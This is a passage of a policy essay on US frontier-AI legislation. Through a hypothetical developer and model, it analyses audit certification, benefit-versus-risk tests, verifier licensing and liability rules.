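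Under the bill, the lead auditor would sign the audit, and the verifier's lead partner would certify that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill's sections on audits and verification require no equivalent signature from any of the developer's officers. An executive certificate would fill that gap, and the verifier would be well placed to check it. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its framework, and that officer would be an obvious person to sign the certificate.

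### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The July text defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The obvious way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose Curlew will produce $2 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion.

| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Expected yearly loss | Result |
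|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.1 billion | Passes easily |
| 1 in 60 | About $1.7 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 50 | $2 billion | Benefits and expected loss are equal |
| 1 in 20 | $5 billion | Fails |

Nobody can currently tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 20 chance with any confidence, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would also need to estimate the benefits, and someone good at testing for weapons risks may not be good at that.

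The test also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful. If Curlew's benefits were worth $20 billion a year, it could pass with a 1 in 6 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Few people would call that acceptable, especially since the customers who benefit may not be the people who get hurt. A legislature could prevent this by adding a maximum risk that applies however large the benefits are, although verifiers would still have to estimate the risk.

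Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November 2026, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision relies on independent verifiers, sets no binding federal safety standards and does not override stronger state laws. In July, Trahan's office had listed the Illinois act among the laws the bill was meant to displace. Under the revision, the Illinois audits should survive where they are stronger than the federal rules. Hashim and colleagues don't mention whether the benefits test remains, so a drafter who wants to borrow it should first check how the revised bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

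### Auditors without an auditing standard

Cooley's account of the Illinois act has auditors following "generally accepted auditing standards", and the July FRONTIER Act refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches", but neither names a particular standard or approach. In American financial reporting, the first phrase refers to a specific body of rules. Other kinds of audit also have general standards, such as ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on non-financial subjects, and ISO/IEC 42006, which covers audits against ISO/IEC 42001. These standards help auditors plan their work, stay independent and collect evidence.

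An auditor examining Curlew would need to know how many network attacks staff must simulate, whether one unfinished evaluation out of 12 is material, and how to confirm that staff tested the release version. No generally accepted standard for frontier models covers these points, so two competent auditors could give Halden different opinions.

Under the July bill, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Commerce Department would approve them and set minimum requirements. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that competing verifiers could sharpen their methods. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law. They are right that standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. But the developer would choose its verifier, so verifiers would have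 a reason to compete on leniency as well as quality. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but that might be too late for the worst risks.

ARI doesn't think a healthy market in verifiers exists yet. It proposes that government examiners do all the work at first and that accredited verifiers gradually take on some of it. Eventually, each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Only the government would ever judge adequacy. This arrangement would cost more, but if Halden chose a lenient verifier, that verifier would at least have to explain why the one assigned by the government had reached a different conclusion.

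In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. The audits may come well before the standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, President Trump's AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Until a standard exists, an audit report should state exactly what the auditor did. A statement such as "We matched the hash in the test log with the released file for all 12 evaluations" is useful whatever standard the auditor followed, unlike "We conducted our audit in accordance with best practices."

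### Signs of a weak certificate

A narrow scope is often the easiest problem to spot. If Halden's certificate covers "the business interface", a reader should ask which team tested Curlew and whether that team is in scope. A related trick is to certify a product that nobody worries about, such as the customer-service version of a model, while the company's own researchers use a version without safeguards.

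Undated references are just as easy to find. The statement "Halden follows its published framework" could refer to version 5 or version 6, and the web page may show version 7 by the time anyone checks.

Discovering that a company changed a limit takes more work. Suppose version 5 of Halden's framework forbade releasing a model that completed 2 or more of 20 attacks. Testers recorded Curlew's 2 successes on 20 February, which should have stopped the release. On 1 March, version 6 replaced version 5 and raised the limit to 3. A certificate stating that Halden followed version 6 on this point would be true, and a reader who saw only version 6 would have no reason to suspect a change.

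Under the July FRONTIER Act, Halden would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, which gives it until 31 March, 19 days after the release. Halden might have a good justification, for example that it replaced some unrealistically hard networks with easier ones. But the public should hear it before the release, so the certificate should give the result under both limits. An investigator can compare the date of each change with the dates in the test log.

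The last sign is a stack of signatures from subordinates. Executives who certify financial reports often ask the managers below them to sign first, and this can be a good way to collect information. It can also let a fact disappear one step at a time:

1. The biologists' coordinator signs that marking is "on schedule", which is true because they are due to finish in April.
2. The evaluation manager signs that staff have "run all 12 evaluations", which is also true.
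3. The head of testing reads this and signs that "testing is complete".
4. Amadi signs that Halden followed its framework, with no exceptions.

Amadi's certificate is false, though anyone who signed may not have lied. She could have discovered the problem by asking for the 12 results instead of the three signatures. A law can allow officers to rely on their staff while requiring everyone in the chain to use the same definition of "finished" and attach the results. The officer should also have to examine a few of the original records. If a certificate cites only other people's assurances, that is a sign that nobody examined the records.

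### A presumption that knowledge defeats

Now suppose Halden waits. The biologists finish, Curlew passes all 12 evaluations, and in April Amadi signs a certificate that is true in every detail. In August criminals use Curlew to shut down a hospital network, and patients die. It then emerges that in March a security researcher had shown Amadi another experiment, in which Curlew completed 9 of the 20 attacks using a common hacking tool that the framework's test leaves out.

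The table compares two rewards for conformity. One is a rebuttable presumption that Halden took reasonable care, which ends if the victims prove that the company actually knew of the danger. The other is full immunity from the victims' claims.

| What the victims can prove | Limited presumption | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Only that Curlew caused the harm | Halden wins | Halden wins |
| Other careful developers tested their models with the hacking tool | The court decides whether this outweighs the presumption | Halden wins |
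| Amadi had seen the result of 9 in 20 | The presumption ends, and the court judges Halden's decision on all the evidence | Halden wins |

Under full immunity, Amadi knows in March that the extra experiment has no legal significance for claims like these, provided Curlew passes the listed tests. The limited presumption still rewards Halden for finishing its evaluations, and it also gives Amadi a reason to act on bad news that the framework didn't anticipate.

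A rule about actual knowledge has an obvious weakness, which is that companies may prefer not to know. The damage is limited if a company must finish the required tests before it gets any presumption, so that it can't benefit by refusing to look for the listed dangers. For dangers that aren't on the list, the law should treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge and protect employees who report problems. It must also say whose knowledge counts. If only the chief executive's does, warnings will stop one level below. A drafter could write:

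> "A company that has finished every listed evaluation and stayed within every listed limit is presumed to have taken reasonable care in the matters those evaluations cover. The presumption ends if the claimant proves that the certifying officer, or anyone with authority to delay the release, knew of facts showing a serious danger or deliberately avoided learning them. Disclosing an unfinished evaluation may make a certificate true, but it does not entitle the company to the presumption."

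The July FRONTIER Act would give nearly full immunity to verifiers rather than developers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from "willful misconduct", which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the verifier must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of misconduct.

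Some protection from liability is defensible. A verifier with a few dozen employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms might enter the business without a shield. But this shield would cover a verifier that carelessly approved Curlew without noticing 260 unmarked answers. If an attack using Curlew caused $5 billion of damage and injured nobody, no one could sue the verifier, even for deliberate misconduct. Capping a verifier's liability at a multiple of its fee would keep small firms in the market and still give them a financial reason to count the results.
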